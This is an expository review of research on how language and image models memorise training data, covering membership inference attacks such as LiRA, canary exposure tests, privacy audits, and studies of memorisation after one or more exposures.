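Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced an attack called LiRA that makes a separate comparison for each example:

1. Train many reference models in the same way as the target model, some with the example and some without it.
2. Record the loss of each reference model on the example, and fit one normal distribution to the losses of each group.
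3. Calculate how likely the target model's loss is under each distribution, and divide the value for models trained with the example by the value for models trained without it.

The invented figures below show the results of both attacks on a standard legal notice and on the ten-digit code from the beginning of this section. Losses are per-token averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

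| | Legal notice | Random code |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the target model | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Reference models trained with the text | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| Reference models trained without it | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 2.30 ± 0.20 |
| Guess with a fixed threshold of 0.2 | in the training data | not in the training data |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.1 | about 1.5 billion |

The ratio for the notice is so close to 1 that its low loss provides almost no evidence either way. The ratio for the code is overwhelming, although its exact size depends on assuming the losses are normally distributed.

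The difference between the two groups' average losses is counterfactual memorisation measured in loss. But LiRA also accounts for how much the losses vary between models, so it can detect very small effects. If the losses on the finch averaged 0.01 nats with training and 0.03 without, and varied by only 0.004 within each group, LiRA could nearly always detect whether the photograph was in the training data, even though the model would have classified the finch correctly without training on it. Successful membership inference therefore shows that an example affected the model, but not that the model had to train on the example to predict it correctly.

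### Results on language models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested LiRA on a much larger scale than earlier work. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of a collection of web text. They measured success by the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random text left out of training. Guessing would give 0.5.

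When models trained on the usual amount of data for their size, in a single pass, the attack did better than guessing, but its best result was only 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. Its result for the largest model was 0.553. Repeating the data made the attack more successful. For a model with 44 million parameters, the result rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers halved the dataset and trained on it twice.

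According to Hayes and colleagues, attacks that don't use reference models often do no better than guessing. Some earlier papers reported scores of about 0.8 for such attacks, but they compared texts from the training data with texts from after the models' cut-off dates, so an attack could succeed by recognising the age of a text.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily LiRA detected a text and how easily they could extract it from the model. This fits the distinction between a text having a detectable effect on the model and the model memorising it. Extraction depends on how well the model predicts the text, while LiRA depends on how much training on the text changed that prediction.

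Even attacks on fine-tuned models can reveal little. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) attacked small medical text classifiers in four languages after 30 passes through the training data. The attack's accuracy ranged from 50% for French to 59% for English.

The computation that reference models require is still the main obstacle to using the stronger attacks routinely, according to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026). RMIA, a newer attack, reduces this computation by comparing an example with many other texts, and can work with only one or two reference models. Hayes and colleagues tried both RMIA and LiRA and found LiRA more effective for their language models.

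### False positives

An attack can be right more often than chance and still be unreliable about any one example. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 candidate texts were in the training data. An attack that detects half of them but also flags 10% of the others flags 500 texts correctly and 900 wrongly. An attack that detects only 5% of them and flags 0.1% of the others flags 50 texts correctly and about 9 wrongly. The second attack misses most of the training texts, but a text it flags is far more likely to have been in the training data.

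For this reason, Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by how many training examples they detect at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this standard, and LiRA was about ten times as powerful. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can be added to existing attacks and is meant to limit the share of accusations that are false. In the example, that share is 64% for the first attack and about 15% for the second.

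Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the attacks often wrongly flag unseen examples that closely resemble one in the training data. They conclude that the attacks can identify a subpopulation that a model has memorised, but not which examples in it the model trained on.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, make a more fundamental objection. They consider a writer who wants to prove in court that a company trained a model on a particular article. The writer would need to show that the model's low loss on the article would be very unlikely if the company had left it out:

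false-positive rate = Pr[loss on x < threshold], for models trained without x

Estimating this probability requires models trained without the article. Outsiders cannot train them because the company's training data and methods are secret and retraining would cost too much. Researchers have therefore often measured how frequently an attack flags other texts known to be absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that this rate is a different quantity. In their example, models trained without the article have a loss of 0 on it half of the time and 1 otherwise, depending on the randomness of training. Their loss on every other absent text is always 1. Flagging texts with a loss below 0.5 would then produce no false positives on the other texts but would wrongly flag the article half of the time.

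Finding suitable texts for comparison is also difficult. Texts written after the model's cut-off date differ in subject and vocabulary from older ones. Unpublished drafts of the same article are also imperfect comparisons, because other websites may quote or discuss the published version, which lowers the model's loss on that version even if the company never used the article.

The objection applies equally to inferring memorisation from near-zero loss on a rare example. We cannot use low error rates on other rare examples to determine how often a model trained without this one would predict it well. Researchers who train their own models can measure that rate directly, so the objection does not rule out the laboratory results above.

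Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim extracts as evidence because they assume a model would almost never reproduce a long passage without having trained on it. The removal experiments show that this assumption can fail for 50-token passages that consist of standard text or have near-duplicates. The assumption is safer for long passages that resemble nothing else. They also propose inserting a randomly chosen string into a text before publication, which makes it possible to calculate the false-positive rate without retraining.

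## Planting random strings to get a known case

If a researcher draws nine digits at random and adds them to the training data, a model can learn to predict them only by training on them. Near-zero loss on those digits is therefore evidence of memorisation, as it is for pictures with random labels. Researchers call these planted strings canaries, after the birds that miners once used to detect gas.

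Choosing the string at random also provides a comparison without retraining. The researcher was equally likely to draw any other nine-digit string, so the model's losses on those alternatives show what to expect without memorisation. The model may assign higher probabilities to some digits than others, but this does not bias the test, because the draw did not depend on those probabilities. The researcher can therefore calculate the false-positive rate, which is hard to do in ordinary membership inference.

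### Exposure

Three years before the LiRA attack, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, turned this idea into a standard test:

1. Choose a format with gaps, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Fill the gaps at random and insert the result into the training data one or more times.
3. Train the model in the usual way.
4. Compute the model's loss on the planted string and on every other string of the same form, and rank them from lowest to highest.

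The result is a quantity called exposure, measured in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

Nine digits allow a billion possible strings. If the model had not trained on the planted string, every rank would be equally likely, which gives the last column below.

| Rank | Exposure (bits) | Chance of ranking at least this high without training on the string |
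|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

Each additional bit of exposure halves that chance. The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible strings and is only 13.3 bits for a four-digit code, so exposures for different formats are not directly comparable.

Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in the Penn Treebank, a 5-megabyte collection of financial news, and trained a small network to predict the text one character at a time. The planted string had the lowest total loss of the billion possible nine-digit strings, at 10.1 nats. The runner-up, which differed in one digit, had a loss of 12.9 nats.

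A loss of 10.1 nats is far from zero and corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 25,000. The network even gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, although the planted number starts with 2. A search only for near-zero loss would have missed a string that the network had almost certainly memorised.

To check that high exposure has practical consequences, Carlini and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the lowest-loss string by building it piece by piece. For a format with about a billion possibilities, the program always recovered the planted string when its exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. These values can exceed 29.9 bits, the maximum exact exposure for that format, because they are estimates. Ranking every string takes a lot of computation, so the researchers fitted a curve to the losses of a sample and extrapolated from it.

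### More insertions and longer training

Some models memorised a string after far fewer insertions than others. Smart Compose, in the table below, is Google's system for completing sentences in emails.

| Model | Insertions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, Penn Treebank | 1 | Fully memorised |
| Translation from English to Vietnamese, 100,000 sentence pairs | 1 | Exposure of about 10 |
| The same translation model | 4 | Fully memorised |
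| Smart Compose, about a billion word sequences | 1 | Negligible exposure |
| Smart Compose | 10,000 | Exposure of about 10 |

Each insertion adds one copy of the string to the dataset, and a model trains on that copy once per pass through the data. Smart Compose trained on each copy fewer times than the smaller models did, which partly explains why it memorised so little.

To follow memorisation during training, Carlini and colleagues trained a network on a tenth of the Penn Treebank, with a string inserted near the start and the data in the same order on every pass. Exposure jumped each time the network trained on the batch containing the string, then tended to fall until the next pass. It reached 3 bits after one pass and 8 bits after three.

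Another experiment used only a twentieth of the data so that the network would soon overfit. Held-out loss fell until pass 10 and then rose. Exposure climbed quickly until the same pass and then levelled off, with the planted string ranked first from then on. The network had therefore memorised the string while it was still getting better at predicting new text. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss, a common safeguard against overfitting, would not have prevented the memorisation. Dropout and weight decay had no measurable effect on exposure.

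Average training loss was also a poor guide to memorisation. Carlini and colleagues trained networks of the same size with different batch sizes, and all reached nearly the same training and held-out loss. For one size of network, average exposure was 9.0 bits with batches of 16 examples and 32.5 bits with 128. Exposure fell to between 1.1 and 3.6 bits when they limited how much any single example could change the weights and added random noise to the updates, but this made held-out loss worse.

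### Audits that need only one training run

Planted examples also make it possible to test for memorisation across a whole group with a single model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes the procedure:

1. Prepare many examples and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train one model.
3. Give each example a score, for instance based on its loss.
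4. Guess that the examples with the highest scores were in the training data and those with the lowest were not, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count how many guesses match the coin tosses.

If the model retained nothing about the examples, each guess would have a 50% chance of being right, and the probability of getting at least 75 out of 100 right would be less than one in a million. Such a result shows that training on the examples affected the model, but not which correct guesses were luck. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant that is closer to exposure. The auditor prepares sets of K examples, randomly chooses one from each set to include in training, and guesses which one it was.

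When many examples are planted at once, they can interfere with each other. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) presents a way to choose examples that interfere less. This improved the audits, but they remained weaker than audits that use many training runs.

### Planting ordinary text in larger models

Random assignment works for natural text as well as random strings. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into the training data, and randomly assigned each text a number of copies, from 0 to 256. Before inserting the texts, they removed matching documents from the rest of the training data.

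The texts with no copies in the training data show what losses to expect on text the model was not trained on. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text left out, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies generated from a template | Test questions |
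|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The model may have memorised the biographies better than the book passages. But templated biographies probably vary less in difficulty, which would make the same reduction in loss easier to detect.

Randomly choosing which texts to include in training gives weaker evidence about a single text than making the text itself random. Random choice makes the included and excluded texts alike on average, but a particular book passage may still be easy to predict. Low loss on that passage could therefore reflect either memorisation or predictability, while low loss on nine random digits indicates memorisation.

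Wei and colleagues also found that the same number of copies led to less memorisation in the larger training set. When they inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model showed no sign of having memorised them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout.

### When the input contains the string

Even a random string proves memorisation only if the model cannot find it in the input. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Unmasking the Secret Code* by fine-tuning models on ordinary tasks with planted codes. In one task, a 20-billion-parameter model sorted bank customers' questions by topic. For 64 planted customers, it also had to give a random four-digit reference code. The code appeared in the input in some training runs and was blacked out in others.

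When the input contained the code, the trained model reproduced it every time, and when the researchers substituted a different code, the model gave that one instead. They then hid the code from the input and measured exposure. After each code had appeared 64 times in training, median exposure was below 1.2 bits, close to the 1 bit expected without any memorisation. When the code had also been hidden during training, median exposure reached its maximum of 13.3 bits after only 16 appearances.

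In the runs with visible codes, each code was random and rare, and the model's training loss on the codes was presumably low. But the model had learned to copy the codes from the input rather than remember them. The "rest of the data" in the second step must therefore include the example's own input.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that exposure depends on what else is in the training data. The median exposure for codes that appeared four times was 3.4 bits when all planted codes appeared equally often, but 13.3 bits when some others appeared more often. Wei and colleagues had found little interference between different kinds of inserted text, but their insertions were more varied and made up a far smaller share of the data.

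Timing matters too, though not always in the same direction. The table shows the median exposure for codes that appeared eight times.

| Part of training in which the codes appeared | Constant update size | Update size shrinking over time |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| Middle fifth | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Last fifth | 13.3 | 1.3 |

Later codes had less time to fade when the update size was constant, but the last codes hardly changed the model when updates shrank during training. So the advice Wei and colleagues draw from their results, to put sensitive text early in training, may depend on the training schedule.

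### Invented documents and adjustable memorisation

Random digits look nothing like most text, so some researchers plant fluent documents about invented events instead. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write outlines of fictional events, documents about them in five styles (such as news articles and blog posts), and questions about the details. They then fine-tuned other models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text.

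Before this training, the models could complete almost none of the documents word for word. With enough repetition, they memorised the documents they trained on but still could not complete the held-out ones, so the invented documents worked well as a test of memorised wording. Kirchenbauer and colleagues infer that the documents' realistic style made them quicker to learn than random strings would have been.

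The documents were less reliable as a test of memorised facts. Training on documents about some events improved the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about other events almost as much. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that the documents about different events overlapped more than intended. A correct answer about an invented event therefore does not prove that the model trained on a document about it, whereas reproducing nine random digits would be almost conclusive evidence that the model had trained on them.

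Low loss on a document did not guarantee that a model could use the facts in it. Models trained on the outlines alone reached near-zero training loss but improved least at answering questions. The outlines were few and highly structured, so training repeated them more often and presented each fact in fewer forms.

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, planted test questions and varied how strongly training pushed a model to memorise them. They repeatedly trained on 50 random questions from each of five benchmarks and held out 950 others. Their training objective was

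loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss divides the model's raw scores for each possible token by 0.1 before turning them into probabilities, which exaggerates the differences between the tokens. As α increased from 0 to 1, accuracy on the planted questions rose for all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points. Accuracy on the held-out questions stayed about the same.

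Because the planted questions were chosen at random, the difference between the two accuracies estimates their average memorisation score, but not any single question's score.

### From planted strings to natural examples

Planted strings show that a model can memorise under certain conditions. Applying this result to a natural example assumes that the model learns it about as easily as a planted string, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *The Canary's Echo* (2025), planted texts became steadily easier to detect as they became more surprising to the model, and random tokens were the most surprising and the easiest to detect.

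*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in a 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on company emails. With fewer than 30 repetitions, random tokens were harder to detect than strange but partly coherent text written by a language model. More ordinary text from the same source was the easiest to extract.

The disagreement may be partly due to how many weights training can change. Mitchell and colleagues mostly used a method that trains only a small set of added weights. When they allowed more weights to change, the text that the model memorised best was more random. An audit with random strings could therefore overestimate or underestimate how readily the same model memorises an unusual email.

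Planted strings can also differ from naturally rare examples in how often they are repeated. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that plants 800 email addresses and phone numbers in 8,450 training examples, an average of more than ten copies each. A high success rate across such a set would be weak evidence that a model had memorised a phone number that occurs once. Conversely, Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that low exposure in one test does not rule out memorisation of other records, or even of the same record under a different prompt.

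Exposure can sometimes be measured directly on natural text, if the answer is arbitrary and the alternatives can be listed. Carlini and colleagues trained networks on emails from employees of the energy company Enron, some of which contained real credit card and social security numbers. They compared the loss on each number with the losses expected for other possible numbers. Exposure ranged from 10 to 52 bits for the ten numbers they tested, and their search program recovered three of them.

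The same method gives weaker evidence for a birthday, because there are only 365 candidates. A model that had never trained on the date would rank it first about one time in 365, and ranking it first gives an exposure of only 8.5 bits. Ranking the value of 2 to the power of 100 first among all 31-digit numbers would give an exposure of about 103 bits, but a model that could calculate the value would also rank it first.

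## Text that a language model sees only once

Developers often train a large language model on its main dataset only once, whereas an image classifier may train on each picture dozens of times. A text without copies then contributes to a single update of the language model's weights, and all later updates come from other text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that the Pythia models train on batches of about two million tokens. A 50-token passage makes up about one part in 40,000 of such a batch, and more than 100,000 updates can follow.

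Training on a text once is therefore more likely to lower its loss slightly than to bring it near zero, and later updates may undo the change. If the final loss is near zero anyway, the model could quite possibly have predicted the text without training on it.

### Measuring an effect that fades

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, call the effect of training on a text instantaneous right after the update, persistent at a later checkpoint and residual at the end of training. They estimate all three from the saved checkpoints of one model, without retraining:

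memorisation = (fall in loss on a training batch) − (fall in loss on held-out text)

Residual memorisation is the fall in loss on a batch minus the fall in loss on held-out text, both measured from just before the model trains on the batch to the checkpoint of interest. Suppose the loss on a batch falls from 2.60 nats to 2.30 by the end of training, while the loss on held-out text falls from 2.60 to 2.33. The residual memorisation is then 0.03 nats. This estimate assumes that the two losses would have fallen equally if the model had never trained on the batch. Because it is an average over the batch, it can't show whether the model memorised a particular text.

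### One passage in 32 training runs

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of one passage directly. They trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch. Each had 124 million parameters and was trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text in 9,536 updates. Each of eight random seeds set the starting weights and data order for four models, whose weights were identical, bit for bit, until update 200.

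At that update, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch for three of the four models. Each new row contained a different 194-token passage within the same surrounding text. One passage described Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer in 1964 and whose full name occurs four times in the training data. Another described an invented Beatles pianist, Gizmo Harrington, whose name never occurs there. The third consisted of random keyboard characters. The fourth model, the twin, kept its original row.

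Speck and Shepard tested what a model had learned from one Beatles passage by comparing its loss on that passage with the loss of the same-seed model trained on the other passage. The two models' training data differed only in those 194 tokens.

| Reduction in loss from training on the passage (nats per token) | Invented pianist | Real drummer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 updates later | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| End of training | 0.010, not significant | −0.009, not significant |
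| Detection limit at the end of training | 0.025 | 0.079 |

The early reduction appeared for all eight seeds and both passages, but the evidence for forgetting comes mainly from the passage about the pianist. The early effect for that passage was larger than the detection limit, which is the smallest true difference that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. If the effect had persisted, the experiment would probably have detected it at the end. The early effect for the passage about the drummer was smaller than the limit, so it could have persisted in full without being detected.

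Even a reduction of 0.039 nats per token makes the 194-token passage about 1,900 times as probable. A final difference just below the detection limit of 0.025 nats per token would still make it more than 100 times as probable, so the models may have retained something about the pianist.

Even at its largest, though, the measured effect was far too small to bring the loss close to zero. The models' loss on held-out text was roughly 3.2 nats per token at the end of training. If one exposure lowers the loss by 0.04 nats, a text with a final loss of 0.01 would have had a loss of about 0.05 without that exposure, so the model would have predicted it almost as well. A larger model or a different text might show a larger effect.

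The replaced row had a lasting effect on the weights. The distance between the weights of an altered model and those of its twin grew from about 1.4 after 50 updates to about 235 at the end of training, which is 44% of the distance between twins with different seeds. But the distance was nearly the same for all three passages, including the random characters. An example can therefore permanently change the final weights without the model memorising its content.

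This drift also makes the twin a poor comparison. At the end of training, one group of altered models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage that neither had trained on. That difference is larger than the early effect of training on either Beatles passage.

Speck and Shepard also used only one model size, one dataset and one point in training, and they added the test of passage loss after their planned analysis. Update 200 comes just 2% of the way through training, which left more than 9,000 updates in which the effect could fade. The experiments with planted codes showed that timing can matter.

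The evidence on whether the order of training text affects memorisation in larger models has changed. According to *Position*, the developers of Pythia predicted that models would memorise later text more, but their first experiments found no effect. Later work with better methods, including work by Lesci and colleagues, supported the prediction.

### Reproducing a passage after one exposure

A small reduction in loss can later disappear, and this is compatible with reports that language models can reproduce passages that occur only once in their training data. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined such passages for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given up to 32 tokens of it, produced at least the next 32 exactly. About 94% of the memorised passages in their sample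 occurred at least once per five million training sequences, and they sorted the remaining 6% by hand.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Program code in which the prompt supplies the variable name |
| Variation | 21% | A Bible verse with different spacing or punctuation |
| Induction | 17% | A table of steadily increasing numbers |
| Composition | 8% | A list of drug combinations followed by their abbreviations |

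Some passages that a model appeared to memorise after one exposure had near-copies in the training data that a search for exact strings missed. Others did not need to be memorised, because a checkpoint from before the model saw the passage could already produce it or something very close. Huang, Yang and Potts conclude that apparent memorisation after one exposure is probably an illusion.

Searching might miss a passage that a model memorised after one exposure, so the researchers also tested directly whether models could memorise this way. They took Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at update 80,000, put one new passage into the next batch, and trained for 200 more updates. They used 16 passages published after the original training data ended, and shuffled versions of them. At regular intervals, they measured the longest stretch that the model could reproduce from any part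 of the passage.

The models reproduced the longest stretches of text 25 to 100 updates after the exposure. With 128 sequences per batch, the larger model reproduced at most an average of 12 tokens of the original passages and about 5 of the shuffled ones. Some of the 12 may have been easy to guess. Smaller batches led to longer stretches because the passage made up a larger share of the update. The original training used batches of 1,024 much longer sequences and about half the update size, so a single exposure in ordinary training would probably have had less effect.

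This is good evidence that models of this size need repetition to memorise a long, arbitrary passage word for word. It is weaker evidence about short facts. A birthday takes only a few tokens, and a model could become more likely to give the right date without being able to reproduce the sentence around it.

### Recited and recollected passages

*Don't Forget!* treats some rare passages as memorised and investigates how they survive later training. It calls a passage that a Pythia model can reproduce "recited" if the training data contain more than five copies of it, and "recollected" otherwise. Two control groups cover the same frequency ranges but contain passages that the final model cannot reproduce. Each group has only 32 passages, after filters removed most code and repetitive text.

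The analysis relies on gradient alignment. Any update moves the weights in some direction, and its effect on the loss of a passage depends on how closely that matches the direction in which the passage's own gradient would move them:

change in loss ≈ −(size of gradient) × (size of update) × cos(angle between them)

The cosine is the alignment. The update lowers the loss on the passage when the alignment is positive and raises it when the alignment is negative. When the alignment is zero, the update leaves the loss almost unchanged, however far it moves the weights. Even the update from training on the passage itself has an alignment below 1, because the training algorithm rescales the change in each weight separately.

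The table gives approximate averages for the model with one billion parameters during most of later training.

| Group | Alignment with the passage's own update | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative |
| Recollected | 0.25 | Near zero |
| Control, more than five copies | 0.18 | Near zero |
| Control, at most five copies | 0.18 | Near zero |

Training on a memorised passage therefore lowered the loss on that passage more efficiently than training on a control passage lowered the loss on the control. For recited passages, training on other text kept raising the loss again, so the model needed repeated exposures to retain them. Recollected passages seem to have had little of this interference, which would explain how the model retained them from few copies. But control passages also had little interference, so low interference can't distinguish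 memorised passages from ones the model never learned.

The timing also casts doubt on whether the model memorised the recollected passages at all. Their loss had separated from the controls' loss by about update 1,000. According to Huang, Yang and Potts, the deduplicated training set contains about 98 million sequences, so one pass takes about 96,000 updates. Even a passage with five copies had only about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 updates. Training on the passages themselves can therefore explain little of the early difference. The passages were probably easier to predict than the controls from the start, or had near-duplicates that the count missed.

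Pythia's full training run is about 143,000 updates, or roughly one and a half passes through the deduplicated data. About half of the passages that occur once in that dataset therefore contributed to two updates.

The alignments also come from simulated updates. The researchers inserted each passage into a batch at several checkpoints and calculated how the weights would have changed. They had to estimate part of the training algorithm's internal state and leave out its momentum, the part of each update carried over from earlier ones. The results show how the model would have responded to a passage at each checkpoint, not how it responded during its actual training on that passage.

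Extraction was less reliable than expected. The researchers took their memorised passages from an existing list, but could not reproduce the extraction for 10 to 20% of them. Most of the tokens still matched, and the researchers suspect that small numerical differences between computers caused the failures. Whether a passage counts as memorised can thus depend on a single close choice between two tokens.

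At update 10,000, a simple classifier based on loss alone correctly predicted whether the final model could reproduce a passage 84% of the time for the model with one billion parameters and 77% of the time for the one with 6.9 billion. Adding alignment and related measures raised these figures to 91% and 88%. Larger models have lower losses even on passages they cannot reproduce, so a low loss is weaker evidence that they can reproduce a passage.

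### Latent memories

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, argue that a model can retain a passage after one exposure even when it seems to have forgotten it. They studied the open models Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. To exclude simple patterns, they kept only passages that a standard compression program could not shrink below 80% of their original size. They counted another text as a repeat if it shared at least 30 tokens with the passage.

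One test gave the model 32 tokens from a passage and counted how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn the 64 tokens it generated next into the true continuation. Most passages were far from memorised at every checkpoint. For individual passages, the number of edits rose and fell during later training, but the average showed no clear trend. The spread also did not grow, though it would have if the changes had accumulated at random.

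Some passages needed more than 50 edits at update 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 updates, although the search found no repeats of them. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. To recover them earlier, they made 200 copies of the model at update 10,000, added a little random noise to every weight, and kept the best result for each passage. This brought the model's output for the latent passages about as close to the true text as later training did. It did not work for passages that the model had failed to memorise or had not yet trained on. Generating 200 continuations from the unaltered model did not recover the latent passages.

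The latent passages also had much lower losses than the others, and Duan and colleagues propose using low loss to detect them. If they are right, a model may have memorised a text that it does not currently reproduce, and measuring the loss would detect this better than an extraction test.

However, text that the model could largely predict from similar examples should also have low loss and be easy to recover. Duan and colleagues chose the latent passages because the model later reproduced them, but apparently did not choose the unseen passages in the same way. A fairer comparison would use unseen passages that the model also came to reproduce.

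The paper's two printed examples strengthen this doubt. One is a website disclaimer telling readers to check product claims with the manufacturer, and the other is an automatic chat message directing Spanish speakers to a different help channel. At later checkpoints, the model answered the second prompt with a reworded message that included instructions for joining the channel, which suggests that it had trained on other versions. A search for 30 consecutive matching tokens would miss a version that differs every 20 tokens. We cannot tell from these results whether the model had a latent memory of the passage or learned the text from near-duplicates without comparing it to a model trained on the same data minus the passage.

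### Larger models forget less

The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and several studies suggest that larger models retain more. Lesci and colleagues found stronger and more persistent memorisation in larger Pythia models. Huang, Yang and Potts found that a 2.8-billion-parameter model could reproduce longer passages after 20 exposures than a 160-million-parameter model could after 40. In *Don't Forget!*, the updates that made models lose passages they could recite interfered less with those passages in larger models.

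Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation based on rare tasks, meaning kinds of problem that occur seldom but in many different instances. In their simplified mathematical model, each task requires several features, and a network with room for N features learns the N most useful ones:

usefulness of a feature = frequency of the task × reduction in the task's loss from learning the feature

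Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and has four features that reduce its loss by 1, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.06. Multiplying each reduction by the task's share of the data gives the features' usefulness, which is 0.95, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.06. A rare task makes up the other 5% and has one feature that reduces its loss by 1, so that feature's usefulness is 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only the common task, however long it trains, while one with room for five also learns the rare task.

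To study forgetting, the researchers withheld the rare task for as many as 1,280 updates at a time, then put all the missing examples into one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Small networks improved on the rare task after each of these batches but lost nearly all the improvement before the next one. Larger networks kept part of the improvement and built on it. Once the larger networks had learned the common tasks, those tasks produced only weak updates, which did not overwrite what the networks had learned about the rare task.

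The researchers then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text plus an invented task. They chose 100 tokens, gave them a hidden order, and trained the models to compare pairs, holding out half of the 10,000 possible pairs. Only the larger models learned the task when it was rare. These models also did well on the held-out pairs, so they must have learned something about the order and not just memorised the pairs.

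Gradient measurements supported this explanation. In the neurons most important for the task, the alignment between updates from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task averaged 0.10 for a model with 20 million parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.09. For a model with a billion parameters, the average was almost zero and the standard deviation was 0.02. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the larger model's progress on the task much less. The experiments did not cover much larger models or extremely rare tasks.

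A larger model is more likely to remember an example after a long gap, which makes memorisation a more plausible explanation for near-zero loss on a rare example. But it can also infer a general rule from what it retained of several examples seen far apart in training, and then predict further examples without having memorised them.

### Several passes in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are usually much smaller than the original training data, and training often makes several passes through them. Each example then repeats after fewer updates, and near-zero training loss becomes common.

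In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) describe fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss dropped suddenly at the start of the second pass, from about 0.8 to 0.5, and again at the start of the third, to under 0.2, but stayed fairly level within both passes. They first suspected a software error, but other developers reported the same pattern with different code. The loss was logged before each update, so the first drop must reflect what the model retained from seeing each question once.

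A second run provided better evidence. Howard and Whitaker kept the questions in the same order on every pass, and raised the update size at the start of each pass before gradually lowering it. On the second pass, the loss was lowest for questions the model had first seen when updates were large, and higher for those at the beginning and end of the pass, when updates were small. Memorisation from one exposure would explain this pattern more easily than general improvement at the task.

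The report is informal. It relies on reading loss curves by eye, gives no losses for individual questions, and includes no comparison with a model trained without a chosen question. It also does not rule out that the model may have learned part of an answer from related questions, in which case the question was not rare in the relevant sense. A loss of 0.2 nats corresponds to a probability of only about 0.82 for the right answer.

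In a further run, with three passes, the loss on held-out questions rose during the last pass, while the accuracy of the model's ranked answers to them kept improving. Howard and Whitaker attribute the higher loss to overconfidence, since a wrong answer adds far more to the loss when the model is confident in it.

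## What theory says about fitting rare examples and test error

Feldman proved that when data has a long tail, a learner that gets its singletons (training examples that are the only ones of their kind) wrong will, on average, make more errors on new data than necessary. Statisticians have traditionally treated a perfect fit to odd cases as a sign of overfitting.

### Feldman's theorem

The basic model has N kinds of example. All examples of a kind are identical and share one label. Each kind's frequency is picked at random from a list of values, called the prior, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. The learner is not given these frequencies. Labels are also drawn at random, independently of the frequencies. The learner trains on n random examples and then labels new ones from the same distribution.

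The cost of mislabelling a kind depends on how often it will appear again. A kind with frequency α has a probability of nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once in the training data. Weighting each possible frequency by this probability gives the expected frequency of a kind that appeared once:

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here E is the average over the possible frequencies of a kind. The theorem is then

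expected test error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

The lowest achievable error is that of the best learner with the same limited knowledge, not that of a perfect predictor.

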